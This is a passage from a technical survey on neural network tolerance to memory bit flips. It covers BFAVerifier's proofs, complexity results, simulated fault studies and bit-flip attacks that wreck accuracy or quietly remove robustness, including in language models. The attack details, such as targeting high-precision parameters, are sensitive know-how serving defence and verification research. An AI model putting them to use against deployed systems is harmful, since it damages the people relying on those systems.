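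Grouping the flips lost almost no precision. The share of parameters that only the baseline proved safe rounded to 0.00%, and BFAVerifier proved a few safe that the baseline did not. Without the midpoint splits, that share would have been as high as 0.59%.

### Settling the undecided parameters

A parameter on the list may still be safe, because the straight-line bounds are loose even when the weight has a single value. BFAVerifier therefore encodes the remaining question as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The whole-number variables represent which flip occurs and the state of each ReLU.

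For the weight of −1 in the example, the program would use four switches, δ₁ to δ₄, each equal to 0 or 1:

w = −1 + 8δ₁ − 4δ₂ − 2δ₃ − δ₄.

Setting δ₁ to 1 flips the sign bit and gives w = 7, while setting one of the other switches to 1 instead gives −5, −3 or −2. Every undecided parameter has switches like these, and a constraint requires exactly one switch in the whole network to be 1. Other constraints describe the input region and the layers, and require some incorrect class to score higher than the correct one.

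A solver then looks for values that meet all the constraints. A solution consists of a parameter, a set of flips and an input that the damaged network gets wrong. If there is no solution, the network tolerates all the faults. Together the two stages are sound and complete for ReLU networks. For sigmoid and tanh units, two smooth alternatives to the ReLU, Zhang and colleagues use only the first stage and claim only soundness.

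The first stage uses a GPU version of DeepPoly with an option that keeps its bounds sound despite floating-point rounding. The second uses Gurobi, a commercial solver that works in floating point and accepts small violations of its constraints. As described in the previous section, Jia and Rinard exploited rounding to contradict verdicts from MIPVerify, which also uses mixed-integer programming. A proof that depends on the second stage could be wrong for the same reason when the margin is close to zero.

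### Collision-avoidance networks

DeepPoly could prove few of the standard safety properties on the original ACAS Xu networks. Zhang and colleagues therefore took 45 retrained networks of the same shape, with an average accuracy of 86.6%, and quantised them to 8 bits. They found 55 combinations of network and property that a verifier could prove when no bits were flipped. For each combination, they checked whether the property still held under up to 1, 2 or 4 bit flips in any one parameter, which gave 165 tasks with a time limit of one hour each.

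| Situation and required advice | Tasks | Proved | Falsified | Timed out | Parameters proved safe in stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder ahead, closing: weak left | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Intruder ahead, closing: weak right | 27 | 1 | 26 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Intruder ahead, closing: strong left | 24 | 0 | 23 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Intruder ahead, closing: strong right | 27 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 99.7% |
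| Intruder near, from the left: strong right | 21 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 98.0% |
| Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 42 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 99.5% |
| Total | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 | |

All 55 properties held for the intact networks. With bit flips allowed, BFAVerifier proved the property in 14 of the 165 tasks and found counterexamples in 133. Thirteen of the 14 proofs concern a distant intruder.

The tasks overlap, because a property that fails after one flip also fails when more flips are allowed. The first five rows cover 41 combinations of network and property, and all but three of their 123 tasks ended in a counterexample, so at least 38 of the 41 one-flip tasks did. In nearly every case where an intruder was close or closing in, the network had at least one bit whose flip alone could make it give the wrong advice for some input in the proved region.

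These failures are compatible with the high percentages in the last column. If the first stage proves 99.9% of 13,305 parameters safe, about 13 remain unproven, and one critical bit in any of them voids the certificate. For the property with 98%, about 270 remain unproven. Some of the unproven parameters may still be safe.

The first stage took about six minutes per task on average. The second took between 4 seconds and nearly 4 minutes, depending on the property. The midpoint splits helped here as well. Without them, proofs fell from 14 to 11 and timeouts rose from 18 to 25.

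The undecided parameters were more common in the early layers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that errors there spread through the rest of the network. In small digit classifiers, they found more undecided parameters in the middle layers, so the pattern does not seem to be general. Engineers could also use a list of these parameters to decide which weights to protect, which a later section covers.

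### Digit classifiers

The tests on handwritten digits (MNIST) used 20 images per network. Each image had three input regions, with radii of 0, 2 and 4, presumably counted in grey levels. All the regions were robust before any bits were flipped. At radius 0 the region contains only the image itself, so the test checks whether a flip can make the network misclassify that image.

For the 12 smallest networks this gave 2,160 tasks. Zhang and colleagues write that BFAVerifier "successfully verifies the absence of BFAs" (bit-flip attacks) in all of them. But their detailed results show that it resolved all 2,160 tasks, often by finding a successful attack. These are the results for 8-bit networks with one flip and radius 0:

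| Hidden layers × units in each | Proved | Falsified |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 × 30 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 × 50 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 × 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 × 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 × 50 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 51 | 69 |

In 69 of the 120 tasks, one flip was enough to change the answer on an unaltered image. Each of those 69 images must also fail at the larger radii and with more flips, which makes nine failed tasks per image. So at least 621 of the 2,160 tasks ended with a counterexample.

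Tolerance varied widely between similar networks. The 3 × 50 and 5 × 30 networks tolerated every permitted bit flip on all 20 images, while the 5 × 50 network failed on all 20. One critical bit that affects most images could explain this failure, although the paper does not report whether the same bit was responsible each time. The averages do not show this difference, because the first stage proved 99.9% of parameters safe in all three networks.

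Networks with 100 units per layer did much better. The next table combines results for a network with three hidden layers and one with five, allowing up to 1, 2 or 4 flips in one parameter. Each row covers 120 tasks.

| Bits per parameter | Radius | Proved | Falsified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 118 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 76 | 5 | 39 |
| 8 | 0 | 119 | 1 | 0 |
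| 8 | 2 | 114 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 65 | 6 | 49 |

BFAVerifier proved 612 of these 720 tasks, falsified 20 and ran out of time on 88. The paper's summary table lists all 360 tasks for the three-layer architecture as solved, but its columns add up to 326 solved and 34 timeouts. For versions of that architecture with other activation functions, the first stage alone proved 347 of 360 tasks with sigmoid units and 311 of 360 with tanh units.

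Four flips can turn a 4-bit parameter into any other 4-bit value, so the first row means that no corruption of a single weight or bias could change either network's answer on any of the tested images.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger networks seem to tolerate flips better, and that using fewer bits per parameter also helps. The first conclusion is plausible, since one weight usually contributes a smaller share of each sum in a wider layer. But the 5 × 50 network did worse than two smaller ones, and the ACAS Xu networks have more units than some of the digit classifiers that withstood the flips. The effect of bit width is small in this table, with 7 failures at 4 bits and 13 at 8 bits. The many timeouts at radius 4 could change that comparison. When the researchers raised the time limit to four hours, BFAVerifier settled more of these tasks, mostly with proofs.

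A network's property can survive bit flips in one parameter, and this can sometimes be proved, but an ordinary certificate is not a reliable sign of it. Every task began with a property that held for the intact network, yet the share that survived the flips ranged from almost none, for nearby aircraft, to all, for single digits in the wider 4-bit networks.

### How far these proofs reach

The networks are small compared with the largest benchmarks in ordinary verification. The largest has about 6.1 million parameters, but the researchers tested only a sample of them. The largest network with reported results for every parameter has 129,900.

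Sampling can estimate how common vulnerable parameters are, but it cannot prove that there are none. If one weight in 10,000 is vulnerable, a sample of 100 weights will miss every vulnerable one 99% of the time, even though a layer with a million weights would contain about 100 of them.

Checking every parameter of the largest network would take far longer. The first stage took about 34 minutes per task for networks with 100 units per layer when the radius was above zero. A network with more parameters requires more runs, and each run takes longer. If the time per run grew in proportion to network size, a network 47 times as large would take about 2,200 times as long, or around seven weeks per task on the same hardware.

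The fault model covers one parameter at a time. Zhang and colleagues justify this by arguing that common attack tools usually flip only one bit and that flipping several chosen bits is difficult. The same analysis can handle two uncertain parameters at once, but it would have to check every pair, about 88 million for an ACAS Xu network. The researchers leave an efficient way of grouping the pairs to future work.

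The proofs are also limited to flips in the stored integers for weights and biases. They don't cover errors in activations or arithmetic, or in the step size, which a device also has to store and which converts each layer's integers into weights. If the step size is in floating point, flipping its sign bit reverses the sign of every weight in the layer. Some software also expands the integers into floating-point copies before it runs the network. The proofs don't cover flips in those copies, and one such flip can multiply a weight by 2^128.

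Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at many positions in an image. A flip in one shared weight therefore affects many positions, but it still counts as one faulty parameter. The bounds become looser, however, because the uncertain weight enters many sums. Zhang and colleagues describe how to convert a convolutional layer into an ordinary one but report no results for convolutional networks.

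### Why flips are easier to verify than boxes

Flips and boxes both make the weights uncertain, but the resulting verification problems have very different computational complexity. Zhang and colleagues prove that the bit-flip problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a short piece of evidence for every "yes" answer. Here the evidence is an input and a set of flips. The computer applies the flips, runs the network on that input and checks whether the property fails.

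That evidence shows that a network is vulnerable, so the search for a harmful fault belongs to NP. Proving tolerance belongs to co-NP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has short evidence. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) uses the same distinction and lists ordinary verification of ReLU networks as co-NP-complete. By this measure, allowing a fixed number of faulty parameters multiplies the number of cases but does not move verification into a harder complexity class.

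The bit-flip problem is at least as hard as ordinary verification. The proof uses a larger network made of parallel copies of the original, one more than the faults can affect, and requires at least one copy to have the property. Since the faults always leave at least one copy unaffected, the answer is the same as for the original network without faults.

Wurm shows that if each weight can instead take any value in a continuous interval, finding a harmful choice of weights is complete for the existential theory of the reals. The basic problem in this complexity class is to decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The class contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger, although nobody has proved this.

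In ordinary verification the weights are constants, so each sum is linear in the unknown activations. The problem is harder when the weights are unknown too, because each term then multiplies an unknown weight by an unknown activation. Wurm's proof uses these products to write polynomial equations as networks.

Suppose a network has one input, fixed at 1, and each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs. Three of the weights, a, b and q, can each take any value between 0.5 and 2.

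1. Two units multiply the input by a and by b, so their outputs are a and b.
2. The network uses q in two places. One unit multiplies the input by q and outputs q, and another multiplies the output a by q and outputs qa.
3. The output counts as unsafe if q = b, qa = 1 and b + b = a.

The first two conditions give ab = 1. With a = 2b this becomes 2b² = 1, so the only unsafe weights are b = q = 1/√2 and a = √2. A complete verifier has to solve this quadratic equation to decide whether the box is safe, and a larger network can encode a large system of such equations.

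The example has no ReLUs and only one input. For a fixed network of this kind, a linear program can efficiently check a property over a whole region. Wurm's theorem shows that uncertain weights alone make the problem complete for the larger class. This holds even if the intervals narrow as the network grows, with widths inversely proportional to any fixed power of the number of parameters, so more precise hardware does not remove the worst case. For ReLU networks, proving that every network in the box is safe is complete for the class of complementary problems.

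Many complete verifiers, including BFAVerifier's second stage, turn the question into a mixed-integer linear program. Wurm shows that no such program of reasonable size can express every weight-box problem unless NP and the larger class are equal. The interval methods of the previous section remain sound, but they avoid this difficulty by sometimes returning "unknown".

This difficulty doesn't arise with bit flips because digital memory holds only finitely many values. The unsafe weights in the example are irrational, so no stored number equals them. When one integer can take at most 162 faulty values, a verifier can fix each value in turn and solve an ordinary linear problem. The mixed-integer program also stays linear because its switches can only be 0 or 1, and linear constraints can describe the product of such a switch and a bounded activation.

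Wurm leaves open two cases close to the ones BFAVerifier handles. The first is independent boxes in a fully connected network. The hardness proof requires a weight that the network uses in two places, like q above. Convolutional networks share weights in this way, but a fully connected network uses each weight in only one place. The second case is a single uncertain weight, which Wurm thinks is probably NP-hard but probably not as hard as the general box problem.

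Wurm discusses two related results from 2026 that change the problem in other ways. Soltanalian studied networks whose weights receive small random changes before verification starts. Under a standard assumption, exact verification stays hard on average over those changes, so the worst-case difficulty does not depend on a few unusual weight settings. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer showed that verifying networks that compute in fixed-width arithmetic is complete for PSPACE, a class that contains NP, if the property can refer to individual bits. BFAVerifier treats a quantised network as a real-number function during inference, which keeps the problem in a lower complexity class but requires a separate argument to account for rounding.

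Newer verifiers have focused on continuous weight changes. *NNV3* (2026), the latest version of a general verification tool, adds a method called ModelStar, which lets weights vary within intervals while the input varies too. The paper's reasons for adding it include quantisation, numerical imprecision and hardware faults. ModelStar represents the possible activations as star sets, which are defined by linear constraints. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) covers analog chips, in which manufacturing differences slightly shift the behaviour of every unit. Its sets use polynomials, which can describe products of uncertain quantities more closely than linear constraints can. The method works on fully connected and convolutional networks, including digit classifiers.

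Both methods suit hardware in which many values are slightly wrong at once, a case that BFAVerifier does not cover. In digital memory, where one value may be badly wrong, an interval that spans all the flips of a weight also includes values that no flip can produce. A proof for the whole interval is still valid, but if the proof fails, only checking the individual values can show whether a real flip violates the property.

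## Simulated bit flips and the loss of accuracy

Verifying a network against every permitted flip takes too much computation for most networks in use, so for larger networks researchers simulate faults instead. They change some of the stored bits, run the altered network on test inputs and count how many it still classifies correctly. The loss of accuracy can depend on which bits are flipped. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) found that flipping 100 random bits in an image classifier lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point, while flipping 13 chosen bits in the same network reduced its accuracy to that of random guessing.

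The two results come from different experimental designs, and there is a third design in common use:

| Design | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flip every bit, one at a time | Which single flips cause a given loss of accuracy | Flips that do harm only in combination |
| Flip random bits at a fixed rate | The average loss at that rate | Rare bits that do great harm |
| Search for the most harmful bits | That a certain number of flips is enough to cause a given loss | Smaller or worse sets of flips that the search did not find |

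### Flipping every bit in turn

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) studied 19 image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point parameters. They called a parameter vulnerable if flipping one of its bits reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10% of its original value. For a network that starts at 98.8% accuracy, the flip has to bring accuracy below about 88.9%.

The researchers ran the complete test on only the eight smallest networks, which classify MNIST digits and have 21,840 to 85,670 parameters. The same test on VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, would have taken about 942 days. For the CIFAR-10 networks, they flipped only the exponent bits. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they flipped only the top exponent bit in samples of 20,000 parameters. Because these reduced tests left out bits, their counts can be too low but not too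 high.

| Dataset | Networks | Vulnerable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 45–51%, except for one network with 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 41–47% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 41–49% |

Some single flips did far more damage than the criterion requires. Hong and colleagues report in their abstract that most of the networks contain a parameter where one flip removes over 90% of the accuracy, but in their introduction they report this for all 19.

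Flipping the top exponent bit, which multiplies a typical weight by 2^128, caused most of the damage. In the five networks for which the researchers counted flips by direction, every damaging flip turned a 0 into a 1. Turning a 1 into a 0 in the exponent only shrinks a weight, and flipping the sign bit changes it by only twice its magnitude.

About half of the parameters are not vulnerable because of the ReLU. If a negative weight becomes enormous, the unit's sum usually becomes a large negative number, so the ReLU outputs zero and the network loses only that unit. An enormous positive weight instead produces an activation large enough to outweigh all the others. When the researchers replaced the ReLU with a function that lets negative values through, the vulnerable share rose from 50% to 99%.

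Damaging flips in half of the parameters still involve only a small share of the bits. In the LeNet-5 digit classifier, 28,902 flips in the sign and exponent bits were damaging, or about 1.5% of the network's almost two million bits.

The researchers also flipped every bit of an 8-bit version of LeNet-5 and found no vulnerable parameters. A binary version, with one-bit weights in all but the first layer, had 623 vulnerable parameters, or 1%. But a 10% loss of accuracy is a coarse criterion. For the 8-bit network, it means about 990 more errors on the 10,000 test images, so a flip that caused 900 more would count as harmless. BFAVerifier, which checks one image at a time, found harmful single flips in other 8-bit digit classifiers.

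### Random errors at a given rate

Chips can save energy by running their memory below its rated voltage, but some memory cells then fail. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, simulated these failures by flipping each stored bit independently with a fixed probability. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had 5.5 million weights of 8 bits each, or 44 million bits. The accuracies below are averages over 50 random error patterns. A dash marks a bit error rate that the comparison did not include.

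| Version of the network | No errors | 0.05% of bits | 0.5% of bits | 1% of bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step size for the whole network | 95.4% | 14.0% | 9.3% | – |
| One step size per layer | 95.6% | 94.5% | 75.2% | – |
| Per layer, with better rounding and encoding | 95.7% | 94.9% | 88.7% | 68.0% |
| The same, trained with limited weights and random errors | 95.4% | – | 94.4% | 93.6% |

An error rate of 0.05% means about 22,000 flipped bits. These flips lowered the network's accuracy by only about one percentage point when each layer had its own step size, but reduced it almost to the level of guessing when the whole network shared one. Without errors, the two versions were nearly equally accurate. A shared step size has to be large enough for the largest weight in the network, so flipping a sign bit in a layer of small weights changes a weight by many times its normal size.

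Limiting the size of the weights during training also improved tolerance to bit flips. A network with small weights can only reach high confidence by using many of them, so each weight matters less.

Tolerance to bit flips depended on the fault model used in training. One network, trained with a single fixed pattern of errors in 2.5% of its bits, classified 92.6% of images correctly under that pattern but only 38.4% under random patterns at the same rate. Errors outside the weights were also more harmful. In a network with 95.0% accuracy, flipping 0.1% of the weight bits reduced accuracy to 94.6%, while flipping 0.1% of the bits in the input images reduced it to 89.2%.

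Other studies inject one fault at a time to imitate a single-event upset, in which a particle of radiation flips a stored bit. In *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024) injected 155,000 such faults into a floating-point network that labels every pixel of a road scene with a class such as road, sky or vegetation. Each fault flipped either the sign bit, an exponent bit or one of the top three fraction bits, and they measured the share of pixels that changed class.

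The most sensitive parameters were the factors that scale activations in the normalisation layers. Many of these factors lie between 1 and 2, where flipping the top exponent bit gives "not a number". That value spreads through the network and ruins the whole image. Pruning 99% of the network's 31 million parameters hardly changed its accuracy, but made a single flip more damaging on average.

The last layer shows how much an average can conceal. It has one bias for each of the six classes. Flipping the top exponent bit of a positive bias makes the network give that class to every pixel, and flipping it in a negative bias means that no pixel ever gets that class. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues could therefore predict the damage from the share of pixels in each class:

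| Bias | Sign | Pixels that change class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negative | 0% |
| 1 | Positive | 55.09% |
| 2 | Negative | 4.41% |
| 3 | Positive | 73.05% |
| 4 | Negative | 7.47% |
| 5 | Positive | 83.73% |

The average is 37.29%, close to the 34% they measured with random faults, but no single flip causes close to 37% damage. One flip is harmless on these images, and another changes more than four fifths of the pixels.

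### Searching for the most harmful bits

Rakin and colleagues searched directly for the most damaging bit flips, choosing one bit at a time and using the network's gradients to estimate which flip would raise its error most. They applied this search to 8-bit ImageNet classifiers and counted the flips needed to bring accuracy below 0.2% (random guessing gives 0.1%). Each count is the median of five runs.

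| Network | Stored bits | Accuracy before | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 488,806,720 | 56.1% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 93,516,096 | 69.5% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174,381,376 | 73.1% | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204,456,256 | 75.8% | 11 |

For ResNet-18, that is one bit in every seven million. A set of 100 random flips has about a 0.0014% chance of including any of those 13 bits. Other harmful sets exist, so the real chance of serious damage is higher, but still too low to affect an average much.

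These counts are upper limits, because a better search might need fewer flips. A network that withstands one search may also fail under another. When Stutz and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network with better rounding, 160 flips chosen by the 2019 method left an accuracy of 65.6%. Their own search, with more restarts, lowered it to 8.8%, slightly worse than guessing.

In the same experiments, about 440,000 random flips left this type of network with an average accuracy of 68%, while 160 chosen flips were enough to destroy its accuracy. The 68% is an average over 50 patterns and the 160 is the worst result from 80 attempts, so a large gap is expected if most bits are harmless and a few are critical.

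Training can narrow the gap. Rakin and colleagues trained a network against single chosen flips and saw no benefit. By limiting the weights and adding random errors during training, Stutz and colleagues raised accuracy under 160 chosen flips from 8.8% to 85.3%. Accuracy fell to 66.1% with 320 flips and 19.6% with 640. Training against chosen flips gave accuracies of 84.8%, 73.8% and 22.6% at the same three flip counts.

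The location of the critical bits varies between networks. In a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, 20 flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10%, while 20 in the last layer left it at 85%. In the network that Stutz and colleagues attacked, 320 flips in either the first or the last layer reduced accuracy to chance, so protecting only the early layers would not have prevented the loss.

### Mixed formats and language models

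The early searches treated a quantised network as a collection of small integers, but quantised networks usually keep a few parameters at higher precision. Common software stores the biases of an 8-bit image classifier as 32-bit integers, and language models often keep the weights of their normalisation layers in floating point.

Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, measured how much these few parameters matter. They tested six 8-bit image and speech networks and four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.2-3B. Before any flips, the language models scored between 56.5% and 63.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%.

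| Where the random flips fell | Image and speech networks | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the parameters, up to 64 flips | Median accuracy almost unchanged on most networks | Reduced to guessing in at most 12.5% of runs |
| High-precision parameters only, up to 32 flips (64 for language models) | Reduced to guessing in at least 89.8% of runs | Reduced to guessing in at least 81.5% of runs |

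The median number of flips needed in the second row's successful runs varied by model but was at most 24. In ResNet-18, one random flip in a high-precision parameter lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points. The median loss from a flip in an 8-bit weight was zero.

The difference comes from the range of the numbers. Flipping the top bit changes an 8-bit integer by 128 steps and a 32-bit integer by more than two billion. The steps of a bias are finer than those of a weight, but not by enough to compensate. The language models needed more flips because many bits in a floating-point number are fraction bits, and flipping them does little harm.

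Experiments with random flips rarely reveal this weakness, because high-precision parameters take up so little memory. The 8-bit weights make up 90.3% to 99.8% of the parameter bits in the smaller networks, and over 99.96% in the language models. If high-precision parameters make up 0.2% of the bits, 64 random flips miss all of them 88% of the time. The exception is a speech network whose accuracy fell to chance level in 33.4% of the runs with flips spread over all its parameters. This result supports the explanation, because 32-bit integers make up 9.7% of that network's bits.

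Storing the weights in fewer bits did not help, because it leaves the high-precision parameters unchanged. With Llama's weights at about 6 or 4 bits, flips in the high-precision parameters still reduced the model's accuracy to chance in 96% of runs.

The 2019 search also overestimated the number of flips needed. On four of the smaller networks, it took 6 to 19 flips to reduce accuracy to chance level, while random flips in the high-precision parameters took a median of 2 to 4 in successful runs.

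Zhang and colleagues gave biases the same 4 or 8 bits as weights, so their proofs in the previous section do not carry over to a network with 32-bit biases. A verifier has to model the format in which the device stores each parameter. Simulation is the main evidence available for the four language models, because even the smallest is more than ten times the size of the largest network in the 2026 verification competition.

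### Floating-point, integer, binary and lookup-table networks

*From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) compared number formats under random bit flips, averaging about 100 trials at each error rate. The tasks were small ones for low-power devices: classifying digits and clothing, recognising spoken keywords and detecting faulty machines by sound.

The comparison included a lookup-table network, which has no weights in the usual sense. Each unit uses a few binary inputs as an address and outputs the bit stored there. A unit with six inputs stores 2^6 = 64 bits. The last layer's outputs are votes for classes, and the network predicts the class with the most votes.

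| Format | Accuracy under random flips |
|---|---|
| 32-bit and 16-bit floating point | Collapses at around 0.001% of bits |
| 8-bit, 4-bit and 2-bit integers | Lasts much longer than floating point |
| Binary weights | Usable up to about 0.1% of bits |
| Lookup tables | No visible loss at 0.1%, a 2% loss at 10%, an 8% loss at 20%, guessing at 50% |

A rough calculation explains the floating-point result. The basic network in these tests had one hidden layer of 256 units, which gives about 203,500 parameters for digit images. When 0.001% of the bits flip, about two of those parameters have a flipped top exponent bit. Hong and colleagues found that one such flip is often enough to seriously reduce accuracy.

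The same calculation helps explain why, at this error rate, a network with 1,024 hidden units lost nearly 40% of its accuracy on digits while one with 64 units was barely affected. The wider network has 16 times as many parameters, so it has about eight flips of a top exponent bit on average, compared with half a flip in the narrower one. A wider network is not necessarily more fragile per flip. When Hong and colleagues doubled the width of a network and flipped one bit at a time, the share of vulnerable parameters stayed at 50%.

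For integers, Bacellar and colleagues derived the expected squared error. If each bit of a B-bit weight flips with a small probability p, the expected squared change in the stored integer is approximately

p × (1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4^(B−1)) = p × (4^B − 1)/3.

Each term in the sum is the square of a place value. For 8 bits the sum is 21,845, of which the sign bit contributes 16,384, or 75%. The formula's value grows quickly with B, and the researchers conclude that lower precision makes a network more resilient.

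A format with fewer bits also has larger steps, which qualifies that conclusion. If the largest weight in the layer counts as 1, the expected squared change is 1.35p for 8 bits and 1.73p for 4 bits, so the formula alone gives 4-bit weights no advantage. Other experiments are consistent with this. Rakin and colleagues saw no clear relation between the number of bits per weight and the number of flips needed on CIFAR-10. In the best networks that Stutz and colleagues trained, an error rate of 1% left 93.4% accuracy with 4-bit weights and 93.6% with 8-bit weights. Sensitivity to bit flips differs much more between floating-point and integer weights than between integers of different sizes.

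Lookup tables also limit damage because flipping a stored bit changes a unit's output for only one of its possible input patterns, or 1 in 64 for a unit with six inputs. A flipped weight, by contrast, affects every input for which the activation it multiplies is not zero. In networks with an even number of layers, accuracy even recovered at error rates above 50%, because wrong addresses and wrong table entries partly cancelled out.

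These results are averages over random faults, and the researchers did not search for the most harmful table entries. At the highest error rates, they compared lookup-table networks with convolutional networks, which differ in architecture as well as number format. Bacellar and colleagues add that lookup tables cannot yet replace large convolutional networks or language models. A small average loss of accuracy also does not guarantee that a certificate still holds. If a class leads by only one vote somewhere in the certified region, one wrong entry in the last layer can remove that lead.

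### What accuracy says about a certificate

A large loss of accuracy means that many certified properties have failed. Suppose a verifier has proved that a share V of the test images are correctly classified and robust, and that after a fault the network classifies a share A of the images correctly. A certified property can still hold for an image only if the network still classifies that image correctly, so the property has failed for at least a share V − A of the images.

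For the competition classifier described earlier, V was 66.04% and the accuracy was 83.54%. If a fault lowered its accuracy to 10%, the property would have failed for at least 56.04% of the test images, or 85% of those with a certificate. A fall to 70% would not show that the property had failed for any image, because all the newly misclassified images could have lacked certificates.

A bit flip can break a verified property without changing the measured accuracy. An accuracy test runs the network only once on each image, so it can miss a flip that changes the class elsewhere in the certified region, as one bias flip did in the four-bit example.

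Even on the test images, a fault can correct some answers and spoil as many others, so accuracy stays the same even though some certified images are now misclassified. Averaging over many fault patterns loses more information, since one disastrous pattern in a thousand barely changes the average. An attacker can also choose flips that remove robustness with almost no loss of accuracy.

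## Bit flips that keep accuracy but remove robustness or add a backdoor

A network can lose most of its robustness without changing its answer on any test image. In the four-bit network, for example, the certificate covers inputs whose coordinates differ from (1, 1) by at most 0.1, but the undamaged network predicts class 1 at every distance below 1. Flipping the sign bit of the weight from x₂ to hidden unit 1 changes the stored integer from −3 to 5. At (1, 1) the unit's sum is then −0.7 + 0.5 = −0.2, so the unit still outputs zero and both scores stay the same. But the sum becomes positive when x₂ is large enough compared with x₁, and the network predicts class 2 at (0.7, 1.3). The flip reduces the distance within which the network always predicts class 1 from 1 to about 0.24.

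A certificate for a distance of 0.1 survives this flip, and one for 0.3 does not.

### Robustness lost at nearly constant accuracy

In *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping*, Ghavami, Movi and colleagues (2021) simulated bit flips in four image classifiers with 8-bit weights. They had trained the classifiers with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause errors. They searched for bits whose flips lowered a measure of robustness while keeping the loss of accuracy below a set limit.

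| Network | Images | Flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Robustness, ordinary training | Robustness, adversarial training | Robustness after flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-3 | MNIST | 30 | 99.12% | 98.44% | 0.154 | 0.591 | 0.237 |
| FCN-2 | MNIST | 49 | 89.35% | 88.95% | 0.081 | 0.716 | 0.194 |
| LeNet-5 | CIFAR-10 | 71 | 79.83% | 78.90% | 0.163 | 0.504 | 0.201 |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 101 | 72.63% | 72.0% | 0.096 | 0.683 | 0.196 |

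The flips lowered the robustness measure by 59.9% to 72.9% and accuracy by less than one percentage point. They undid 81% to 89% of the gains from adversarial training.

Someone checking only accuracy would miss this damage. LeNet-3 still classified 98.44% of the images correctly. By the bound in the previous section, one could not conclude from this accuracy that certified properties had failed unless a verifier had certified more than 98.44% of the images.

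The measure itself needs care. Ghavami and colleagues start from the smallest input change that alters the predicted class, but replace it with a quantity that is easier to compute:

robustness = average over images of (p₁ − p₂) / ‖x‖,

where p₁ and p₂ are the network's probabilities for its two leading classes and ‖x‖ is the length of the image as a vector of pixel values. This is an average confidence gap. A certified radius is a distance within which no input change can alter the class, and it depends on how fast the gap closes as the input moves, which the formula leaves out.

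The margin and the radius can change independently. The flip described above leaves the margin at (1, 1) unchanged but reduces the radius by three quarters. Another flip, which changes the weight from x₂ to hidden unit 2 from 7 to 3, lowers the margin at (1, 1) by 40% but leaves the radius at 1.

We therefore can't infer from a 60% fall in the average how far the radius shrank for any particular image, or how many certificates would have failed. The networks had no certificates, since adversarial training provides no proofs about individual inputs.

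The published values are also hard to reconcile with the formula. A probability gap cannot exceed 1, and a typical MNIST digit with pixel values from 0 to 1 has a length of about 9, so the formula should give at most about 0.1. The published values may come from rescaled images, or they may be the sizes of input changes that an attack program found. If they came from an attack, they would not be certified radii, because a better attack might find a smaller change.

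Individual images give more direct evidence. Ghavami and colleagues show altered digits that LeNet-3 classified correctly before the bit flips but misclassified afterwards, although it still recognised the unaltered versions. Any certificate covering one of those altered digits would be false for the damaged network. These are selected examples, though, and the paper does not report what share of images was affected.

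Counting failed certificates would require rerunning a verifier on the damaged network for every previously certified image, which Ghavami and colleagues did not do. The closest evidence is from BFAVerifier, which found single bit flips that made previously proved properties of collision-avoidance networks false.

### Adversarial training and fault tolerance

Training for input robustness may or may not also help against faults. By the earlier bound, a network resists input changes if the product of all its layers' gains is small compared with its margin. Its tolerance to a changed weight depends on the gains of the layers after that weight and on the activation that the weight multiplies. Training could shrink the total product while increasing those later gains, which could make the network less tolerant of faults.

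Three studies of fairly small networks found that adversarial training made fault tolerance worse. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, trained four-layer digit classifiers and attacked their inputs and weights together. Adversarially trained networks were at least as vulnerable to weight changes as ordinary ones. Training against weight changes alone did not help against input changes. Penalties based on a margin bound improved resistance to the combined attack. The attack changed every weight slightly, as in a weight box, so it did not imitate bit flips.

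In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and set growing shares of their weights to zero, imitating hardware defects that leave weights stuck at that value. Adversarially trained networks began to lose accuracy at lower fault rates than ordinary ones, and the difference became clear when more than 20% of the weights were set to zero. The adversarially trained networks had also received five extra rounds of training, which may account for some of the difference.

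They also tested the adversarially trained networks after pruning the smallest weights. The table shows average accuracy over five runs, with standard deviations. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Weights pruned | Ordinary images, no faults | Ordinary images, 40% faults | Attacked images, no faults | Attacked images, 40% faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
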